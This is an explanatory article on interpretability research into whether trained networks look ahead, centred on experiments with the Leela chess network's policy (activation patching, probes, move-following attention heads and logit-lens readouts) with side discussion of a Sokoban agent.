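# Mechanistic evidence of look-ahead and planning inside trained neural networks

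## What look-ahead inside a network means and how it is detected

Look-ahead in a neural network is computation inside the trained network that represents future actions or their consequences and uses them to choose the present action. Conventional chess programs look ahead because a programmer wrote a procedure that tries out moves. Some neural networks appear to have learned to do something similar during training, the automatic process that adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The evidence comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. Researchers have searched for look-ahead in a chess network, in agents that solve a box-pushing puzzle, and in language models that seem to choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it.

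Chess engines built on neural networks normally combine a policy network with an external search. The policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, usually with a second output that estimates who is winning. The search is a hand-written procedure outside the network, usually Monte Carlo tree search, that tries out moves and calls the network to evaluate them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how the search follows moves that the network rates highly, along with some it has explored less, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the value back along the moves that led there, which affects the lines it explores next. A move that first looked good can therefore be rated lower once the search considers the opponent's reply. In the comparison in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*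 (2024), the full version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, ran 400 of these simulations, while the "policy network only" version searched a single node, which amounts to no search.

A chess engine can keep much of its strength without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which rates above 2600 on Lichess with one pass through the network per position. Such ratings can vary with how they are measured. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that one searchless agent rates 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz games but 2299 in an engine tournament. Even so, Leela without search plays far better than most people can with hours to think.

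The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban raises the same question. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced an agent that learned the game by outcome training, which is based on how well a whole episode went and not on a correct answer for each step. The agent earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every time step. It is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it an explicit model of how the puzzle responds to a push, yet it rivals agents that plan with such a model. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), its solve rate rises by 4.7% when researchers give it extra computing time by feeding it the opening position ten times.

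One explanation is that these networks have learned a very large number of heuristics, rules that judge a situation by its present features without working out what follows. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often worth playing, and a network could learn to play forks from their geometry alone. Leela has 109 million parameters, enough room for many such rules. Jenner and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that networks of its type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. The rival explanation is that the network works out what will happen next between input and output. The moves alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a large enough set of heuristics would produce the same ones. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that the Sokoban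 agent's apparent planning might come from complex learned heuristics.

### Four claims of rising strength

Claims that a network is "planning" vary widely in strength, and evidence for a weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a strong one. For example, a taxi driver might be approaching a junction, with a river to cross further on.

The weakest claim is that a network contains information about its future actions, meaning that someone could use the numbers it computes now to predict an action several steps later. Similarly, an observer who knows a taxi's lane, the hour and the passenger's address might predict correctly every time that the taxi will cross the north bridge. The driver doesn't need to have the bridge in mind for this to work, and may just always turn left at the church.

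A network looks ahead if its representation of a later action helps determine its present one, so that changing the representation changes the choice. Similarly, a taxi driver looks ahead when they turn left now because they plan to cross the north bridge later, and would turn right if they learned the bridge was closed. The driver only needs to imagine one route to do this.

Search needs several. The driver thinks of the north bridge and of the tunnel, compares them and takes one.

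Finally, an optimizer selects by an objective that it represents. A driver who works this way rates each route by a measure such as minutes to the destination and takes the quickest. If the measure were fuel instead, the same procedure might pick the tunnel. A driver who weighs up both routes and takes whichever feels more familiar is also searching, but it is hard to point to an objective that one could read out or replace. The strict usage comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system of this kind and treats being an optimizer as a matter of internal structure, regardless of behaviour.

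Researchers define these distinctions slightly differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, separates "planning-compatible representations" from "causally active planning sites", which roughly matches the distinction between information and look-ahead. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This requires more than look-ahead but slightly less than search, since an agent could form one plan, find a flaw and repair it without ever considering two alternatives at once.

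### What there is to look at inside a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights fixed during training, then passes on the result. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Because the weights are the same for every input, a representation of a particular future move would have to appear in the activations, which change with the input.

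Leela is a transformer, and so are the language models that researchers have tested for planning. A transformer treats its input as a set of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word; in Leela it is one of the 64 squares of the board. For every token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream (768 numbers per square in Leela), and each layer adds to this list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step through layer ℓ as

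h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the same stream once the attention part has made its addition. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. Information passes between tokens through the attention part, which consists of several attention heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, and the weight fixes how much one position takes over from the other. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each, 360 in all. Its heads can copy between any two squares in either direction, whereas in a language model they copy only from earlier words to later ones. After the last layer the network turns the residual stream into one score per possible move or next token, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

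This layout lets an experimenter ask what Leela stores on the square h4 after layer 10, or what happens if one head stops copying from h4 to g6. The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations from one time step to the next, but these activations form a grid that matches the 8-by-8 puzzle, so an experimenter can ask about single squares there too.

### Probes and their baselines

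A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer and W and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples. It then picks the class with the highest score. To test for look-ahead, the researcher records the activations at one point in a game and labels them with what the network did later.

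High probe accuracy means that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network itself extracts it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also predict a later output from features that correlate with it, even if the network has not planned that output.

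Another danger is that the probe does the computing itself, which is one reason researchers put more trust in linear probes, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves. It never received a board as input, yet probes recovered the full board from its activations. Those probes were nonlinear, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the probes, rather than the network, may have worked out the board. That explanation is less likely because, when the researchers edited the internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one.

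A probe can also pick up something that is only correlated with the property in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, because another probe might have found it.

Control baselines deal with part of this problem. One baseline trains the same probe on random labels for the inputs. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is usually called selectivity, the term Barez and colleagues use. Another baseline trains the probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did this with a probe that predicts where the 3rd move will land (the first player's second turn). It reached 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on the untrained copy, so the probe's own learning can't account for all of its accuracy on the trained network. The probe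 presumably reached 15% on the untrained copy because even random weights pass on some information about the position.

Bush and colleagues used a baseline more relevant to look-ahead, training the same probes on the raw Sokoban board. The current position alone allows a fair guess at the future, since a box beside a target will probably end up on it, so a probe on the activations is evidence of look-ahead only if it improves on that guess. Their probes on the activations beat the baseline by a wide margin. But a linear probe on the raw board is a weak predictor, so beating it shows that the network has done some computation towards the later action, but not whether anything depends on the result.

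### Interventions

To find out whether activations affect the output, an experimenter has to change them and observe the result. The most controlled way is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Whatever the two sentences share, such as the language and the fact that the question concerns a location, stays constant, so the choice of the second input determines what the experiment can detect. The result holds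 only for inputs of the kind tested.

The direction of the copying determines what the experiment tests. Researchers call the original input clean and the altered one corrupted. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the right answer, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. If an output needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component alone is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one does not break it. Jenner and colleagues patched from corrupted into clean, using chess positions that differed in a small detail, so they tested necessity.

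To put a size on such effects, they and many others use log odds. For an outcome of probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

One of the interventions on Leela lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. If the network gave that move a 50% probability, its log odds were ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 before the intervention and −1.88 after it. Log odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the move's probability falls to 1/(1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The same drop in log odds takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. Log odds make interventions comparable across positions with different starting probabilities, but a large drop in log odds may hardly change the probability of a move that started at 99%.

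Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero. It needs no second input, but this makes it less specific, because the output can get worse if the component did anything useful, such as tracking which language the sentence is in. Zero also has no special meaning as an activation value, so some experimenters use the component's average instead. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some networks contain backup heads that take over when the main head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked about a third as important as it was.

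Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average activations in two sets of cases, or the weights of a trained probe. Using a probe's weights tests whether the direction it found affects behaviour. If a direction seems to represent "cross by the north bridge", researchers can add that direction and see whether the taxi turns left. Success shows that the direction influences behaviour but reveals little about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended path.

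All of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a patched activation r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three popular intervention methods and found that each produced activations outside the natural range. Some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

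Grant and colleagues do not conclude that such results are invalid, because an unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from normal ones. The result is misleading if the activation switches on pathways that are dormant in normal operation, and the behaviour then confirms the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason. In a look-ahead experiment, this would mean that a network can respond to an implanted future move even though it does not ordinarily use one in its computation. Patching from a real, closely matched input tends to keep the network closer to its usual range than ablation does, which is a reason to use it when such an input exists.

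Showing that a network searches takes an experiment beyond those that show look-ahead. If altering one represented line of play changes the move, the network used that line. To show that it compared lines, researchers would also have to find the rejected line in the activations and show that making it look better or worse changes which line the network chooses. Jenner and colleagues say that their work on Leela covers a single line of play and does not test whether the network compares lines.

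## How the Leela chess network stores future moves and uses them

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela without external search, so any look-ahead they found had to take place within the network's 15 layers. The network is about the size of the small version of the language model GPT-2, and its training data came from searches by an earlier Leela model.

For each of the 64 squares, Leela receives twelve yes-or-no entries, one for each type of piece on each side. The board always faces the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn to play White and Black separately. Each square also has 64 fixed entries that mark which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, which gives the network the geometry of chess moves from the start.

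At the other end, the network computes the score of a move from two squares. After the last layer, one small network turns each square's activations into a list of 768 numbers, a, for the square as a starting point. Another produces a list b for the same square as a landing point. The logit for a move from source square s to target square t is

logit(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Leela removes the illegal moves from the resulting 64-by-64 grid and converts the rest into probabilities. The logit for moving a rook from d4 to h4 depends only on the final activations on d4 and h4, so anything the rest of the board contributes has to reach those two squares in earlier layers. Jenner and colleagues guessed that future moves follow the same arrangement inside the network, with the activations on a move's source or target square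 representing that move.

The researchers also had to change the network slightly. Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, and it is hard to make a believable altered version of a whole history. Replacing the history with zeros or copies of the current board usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not work out. They therefore trained the network a little further until it gave the same output with or without a history. The adjusted network plays as well as the original.

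### Choosing the puzzles

Most chess positions don't require look-ahead, even from a human player, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that do. They started with 900,000 tactics puzzles from the chess site Lichess. The puzzles come from human games, and each has a single move that keeps the advantage. Each also comes with its principal variation, which is at least three moves long in this set.

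They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves and Leela gave at least 50% to each of them. Little Demon 2 also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the reply was probably obvious and there was probably one particular 3rd move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

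The experiments look for a known line of play, so they had to exclude the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Leela may well represent some continuation when it fails, but there are many wrong ones and no way to tell which to look for.

The experimenters chose these cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on the interpretability results, which rules out one kind of cherry-picking. But the results still describe an unusual 2.5% of a set of positions that was already unusual, and the paper does not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *38.3*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner guessed that the look-ahead always runs to some extent, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely. In many positions, a heuristic would already determine the move, so disabling the look-ahead would change nothing.

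The filter also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the 1st move. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original dataset. Most are sacrifices, where the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Little Demon 2 presumably misses sacrifices more often than other tactics. The effects on Leela are generally much stronger in the same-square puzzles than in the other 17%, so the averages over all 22,500 puzzles mostly reflect how Leela handles sacrifices.

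### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues use a sacrifice of this kind as their running example. It is White's turn, and Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. On the 1st move, White's knight goes to g6 and gives check. The king can't escape to g8 because White's queen covers it, so Black has to take the knight with the pawn on the 2nd move. This opens the h-file, and on the 3rd move White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

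The 1st and 2nd moves both land on g6, and the 3rd lands on h4. Without the mate, White would simply have lost a knight, so whether the knight should go to g6 depends on whether the rook can give mate from h4 two moves later.

To find where the network stores this information, the experimenters used activation patching, which required a second board that was nearly identical but had a different best move. They generated candidates by adding a pawn on an empty square, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, which gives a few hundred legal boards for a typical position. They kept a candidate only if it pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% while lowering Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also dropped any change that clearly improved the position for the player to move, since such changes often just left the opponent's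 queen open to capture. Of the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and h8, so a piece there can block the rook's check and ruin the sacrifice. Little Demon 2's output hardly changes, while Leela's changes completely.

Patching between two such boards picks out whatever makes Leela better than Little Demon 2 at this puzzle. The experimenters argue that a small but decisive change should affect look-ahead but mostly not affect shallow heuristics. However, Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so it could also be better because it has stored more patterns, including some detailed enough to take h6 into account. The patching result alone can't rule this out, so the case for look-ahead depends partly on what the network does with the information.

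### Patching the square where the 3rd move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the early layers, the most important square in the example is h6, because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the last layers it is g6, because the network computes the logit for the knight move partly from that square. In the middle layers it is h4, because the rook will land there two moves later. The square h4 is the same in both inputs and has no part in the knight move.

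The same sequence appears in the averages over all 22,500 puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square averaged 0.55, which would lower a 50% probability only to about 37%. These other squares were the 61 that remain after excluding the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The comparison is demanding because the competing square is chosen separately for each puzzle, after the effects are known.

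The effects behind these averages vary a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they are usually large when they occur, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10% or less, but that some puzzles show no effect at all. The team examined some of these puzzles by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince other people.

Patching the target square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. This is surprising because a player who calculates the knight sacrifice has to consider Black's capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in their dataset to need much computation. Another possibility is that without information about the opponent's best reply, the network has no reason to rate the 1st move lower. The researchers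 also don't know why Leela mainly stores information on the squares where pieces land rather than the squares they leave.

Jenner and colleagues repeated the measurements with Leela's other output, which estimates who will win, and got broadly the same results. The two outputs share nearly all of the network, so the agreement mainly confirms that the effects arise in the shared layers and are not an artefact of how the network scores moves.

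### The head that copies from the 3rd move to the 1st

If the network stores information about the rook on h4 in layer 10 and computes the knight move's logit partly from g6, an attention head has to move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

L12H12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in any position, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest is the weight that governs copying from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. If the largest weight fell on a random pair, this would happen in about one in 4,000 puzzles.

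Setting this single weight to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together has a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is striking because the whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights. The timing also fits, because the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square takes over after layer 12.

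In most puzzles, removing this weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route from the 3rd move to the 1st. In the 17% of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, the comparison reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing this one. L12H12 may do something else in those positions.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

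Copying information from h4 to g6 is only useful if the network has already computed what a rook on h4 would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that many heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. A "knight head", for example, copies information between squares that are a knight's move apart. By inspecting random positions, they found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They also found weaker signs of heads for the other pieces but left them out because few of the puzzles begin with a king move, pawns move and capture in different ways, and Leela probably handles the queen mostly by combining its rook and bishop heads.

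Rook heads could work out the consequences of a rook that isn't yet on h4 by copying information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, including the square of Black's king. To test this, the experimenters took the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and set to zero every weight that copies out of that move's target square, except the link between the move's source and target squares (d4 and h4 in the example). The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble computing what the rook does there.

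The test used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there were further consequences to compute. The knight sacrifice ends in mate on the 3rd move, so it illustrates the method but was not part of the test. In 60% of the puzzles the log odds of the best move dropped by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other piece types, or for a random square, had little effect.

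Patching shows that the 3rd move's target square holds something important, though that could be only the information that the square is free. The ablation goes further, showing that Leela's choice depends on information flowing out of that square along the lines on which the piece that will land there moves. But the attention heads probably have many simpler uses, and the paper does not present them as a full account of the mechanism.

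The order of the steps is also unknown. Jenner told Filan that the network might start with an attractive mate and work out which earlier moves make it possible, or it might start with the moves available now and judge each by its best continuation. Either way, the network would copy information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square, so the experiments can't distinguish the two.

### Predicting the 3rd move with a probe

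The interventions show that the 3rd move's target square is important, but not that the network's activations encode which move it is. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to test whether they do. The probe has the same form as the rule an attention head uses to compute the weight between two squares, because L12H12's weight already tends to pick out the right pair of squares.

The probe starts from t₁, the target square of the 1st move, which one can read off Leela's output. It then gives each square y a probability of being t₃, the target square of the 3rd move:

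Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c )

Here h(y) is the vector of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and U and V are learned 32 × 768 matrices. They reduce the activations of the two squares to 32 numbers each, and the probe takes the dot product of the results. c is a learned bias, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is bilinear because the score is linear in the activations of each square separately. A second probe of the same form uses t₃ to predict the square the piece will move from.

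The experimenters trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square rises through most of the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on the untrained copy. A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time.

The puzzle selection makes such a high figure possible. If the opponent had two good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one they chose, and no probe could predict it reliably. The selection also makes the result harder to explain by simple features of the board. Little Demon 2, a weaker network, gives the correct 3rd move no more than 10% probability even when it is the next move to play. The probe can find that move's target square in Leela's activations two moves earlier.

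Jenner told Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about claims about the mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but so do random changes of a similar size. The team's interventions can stop Leela from finding the right line, but the team had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different, specific move.

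### Moves further ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead the same adjusted network looks. Cruz reused the original set of about 22,000 puzzles to study the 5th move (the solver's third turn) and added about 2,200 longer puzzles to study the 7th (the solver's fourth).

Because the original results depended heavily on whether the opponent captures on the first move's target square, Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, since the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands somewhere else. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the solver's second move captures the piece the opponent has just moved.

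Sorting the puzzles this way shows that the 5th move matters in some kinds of position and hardly at all in others. The effect's strength depends on the last three moves of the sequence, and the ordering is the same for the 3rd and 5th moves.

| What happens in the last three moves | 3-move label | 5-move label | Effect of patching the last move's target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the solver's piece, and the solver then plays elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
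| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves, and the solver captures that piece | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

Cruz takes this as a sign that the network handles the 3rd and 5th moves with similar mechanisms. If it had learned separate rules for each distance, there would be little reason to expect the same ordering for both.

L12H12 behaves similarly. In 11223 puzzles it copies from the 5th move's target square to both the 3rd and the 1st, and in 11234 puzzles from the 5th to the 1st. But in 12334 puzzles it mainly copies from the 3rd move's square, although the proposed rule predicts the 5th. The usual copying from the 3rd to the 1st also disappears in longer puzzles whose first three moves land on different squares.

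Two other heads, L12H17 and L13H3, also seem to contribute in longer puzzles. L12H17 copies almost only from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square, and L13H3 does the same to a lesser extent. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. Cruz also found puzzle types, including 122 and 123, in which patching any single head has little effect, so Leela may use many heads at once in those puzzles.

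The evidence for the 7th move is much weaker. Patching its target square has a small effect in most of the puzzle types tested, and a probe for it does only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The filter for these puzzles was looser and did not require the opponent's reply to be obvious, so the weaker results might come partly from less predictable lines.

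Using probes, Cruz could read the squares of the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy in 12345 puzzles, although patching those squares has little effect. The 4th move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the solver's 5th move. The network evidently has information about the opponent's replies, but it is still unknown whether it hardly uses that information or uses it in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

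### Positions with two good lines

All of the evidence so far concerns one line of play. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and the replies and follow-ups in each line at least 70%. The solver's pieces had to land on four different squares across the two lines, and neither line could depend on checkmate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

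If the two lines are A and B, patching the target square of B's first move makes Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is expected because the network computes a move's score partly from the square where it lands. More surprisingly, patching the target square of B's 3rd move often has the same effect, although that move is two turns away. Leela's activations therefore seem to hold continuations for both lines at once, and damaging one continuation favours the other line.

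This comes close to the test for search set out earlier, in which making a rejected line look worse or better changes the choice. But part of the effect is arithmetic, because Leela's move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score (its logit) raises the probability of the others. If two moves have 50% each and an intervention lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73% with its own score unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that two lines influence the choice in parallel, but the result doesn't require the network to compare them beyond converting scores to probabilities, which every policy network does.

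The samples are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four groups that Cruz plots, and the effects are weaker than those for a single line. In these positions, L12H12 copies information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square within each line, with no significant copying between lines. This fits a network that computes several lines separately, with their scores competing at the output.

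Jenner described an unpublished test to Filan. In hand-made puzzles with two first moves that lead to mate, disabling either move left Leela's estimate of its chance of winning high, but disabling both made it collapse. The estimate behaved as though the network took the better of the two lines, or checked whether at least one worked. The arithmetic of probabilities doesn't explain this result, because the win estimate is a single output and not a set of competing move scores. But the team tried the test on only a few puzzles and never found a way to do it systematically.

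### Whether stored patterns could explain the results

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. In the knight sacrifice, for example, Leela could have memorized a rule that a knight should go to g6 when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8, and a rook can reach h4 with nothing able to block on the h-file. A network with this rule would also have to move information from h4 to g6 before choosing the move. Patching h4 would therefore change its output, and a probe might well predict the rook's move there. But the network would only be checking a list of conditions, some of them about squares that matter later, without computing what happens after the knight moves.

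The attention heads are the best evidence against a purely memorized list of patterns. The same few heads carry information between squares in thousands of different puzzles, wherever the pieces stand, and the piece-movement ablation works for rooks, bishops and knights. L12H12 also seems to respond to similar patterns of squares whether they occur at the start of a line or two moves later. A network with a separate rule for each mating pattern would not need such general mechanisms, but a network could still combine general mechanisms for tracing piece moves with a large store of patterns that determines which squares to check.

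However, L12H12 responds mainly to sequences in which the opponent captures a piece and the solver then plays elsewhere, and it responds more when the sequence ends in mate. This looks more like a specialised mechanism for sacrifices than a general procedure for trying out moves.

Unfamiliar positions might help to distinguish a procedure that works out consequences from a stored pattern, because the procedure should carry over to them better. Cruz found no Lichess puzzles in which Leela's top two first moves were both sacrifices leading to mate on the third move, and so composed some by hand. Even in fairly simple positions, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. A program that tried every line three moves deep would never miss one, although Leela may have preferred a slower win. In one position where it chose neither, L12H12 still gave its largest weights to the squares of the two mating lines,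 though its weights were weak overall.

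## When Leela's final layers overrule its look-ahead

In the position where Cruz saw Leela choose neither mate, the look-ahead may have been working without deciding the move. Jenner and colleagues, who left out the puzzles Leela fails, said explaining its play in general would require a better understanding of how look-ahead combines with simple heuristics. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles Leela fails and found thousands in which the right move is the network's first choice at a middle layer but not at the output.

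### Reading a move out of every layer

Their main tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for language models. It shows what a network would output if it stopped at a middle layer, by feeding the residual stream after that layer straight into the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores. In most language models, this is the same as letting every later layer add nothing.

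Leela needs an adapted version because it also rescales the stream after each addition. With this rescaling, which the equation given earlier leaves out, a layer computes

h′(ℓ) = Norm(α·h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)))

h(ℓ) = Norm(α·h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ)))

where α is about 2.34 and Norm recentres the 768 numbers on each square, divides them by their spread and multiplies them by learned factors. Activations from a middle layer have not yet gone through the later rounds of rescaling, so the output step would misread them. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set Attn and MLP to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling, then passed all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves. Norm also adds learned constants, which they dropped in the later layers. Keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

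This readout has no trained parts. Some other versions of the lens use a small translator for each layer, trained to reproduce the final output, which would tend to erase the differences between layers that the study was looking for.

The lens gives a playable chess policy at every depth, so the researchers entered these policies in a tournament. Each pair played 200 openings, once from each side, and a Leela network with a known rating fixed the scale. The policy read from the input, before any layer, is rated 351. The rating climbs to 993 after layer 5 and then almost levels off, reaching 1,082 after layer 10. After that it rises steeply, to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so the final layer alone adds about 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player would usually score about 97%.

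Leela's leading move can change several times between the input and the output. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the input favours queen moves and the early layers mostly favour captures. The knight move takes the lead at layer 6, loses it at layer 9 to a queen check that throws the queen away, regains it at layer 11, and loses it again at layer 12 to a rook move. At the output, the knight move has 88% probability. A move's lead at a middle layer is therefore a weak sign that the network has settled on it.

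### Puzzles solved in the middle and failed at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the policy at some earlier layer solves it but the final output does not. Leela's final output solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The study's figures imply that about 450 of the puzzles it fails are forgotten, or roughly two in five.

For the main experiments they built a larger collection using Jenner and colleagues' filters, which favour positions that a much weaker network gets wrong. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier correct moves are on the board. In the forgotten puzzles, then, Leela can finish the winning line but doesn't choose its first move.

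One of them is a mate in two. Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and then mates on the next turn. Every other move leaves Black badly behind. The lens gives these probabilities:

| Black's move | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.6% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
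| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The winning capture ranks first at every layer from 0 to 13 and then drops to fourth, behind three quiet moves. Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances is 1.4% in this position, but 99.8% when the network evaluates the position after the capture.

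The early part of this record is poor evidence of look-ahead, because early layers favour captures in general. Layer 0 also gives high probabilities to other queen captures that simply lose the queen. The rise to 88% at layer 12 is more interesting, because it comes after the layers where Jenner and colleagues found the effects of future moves.

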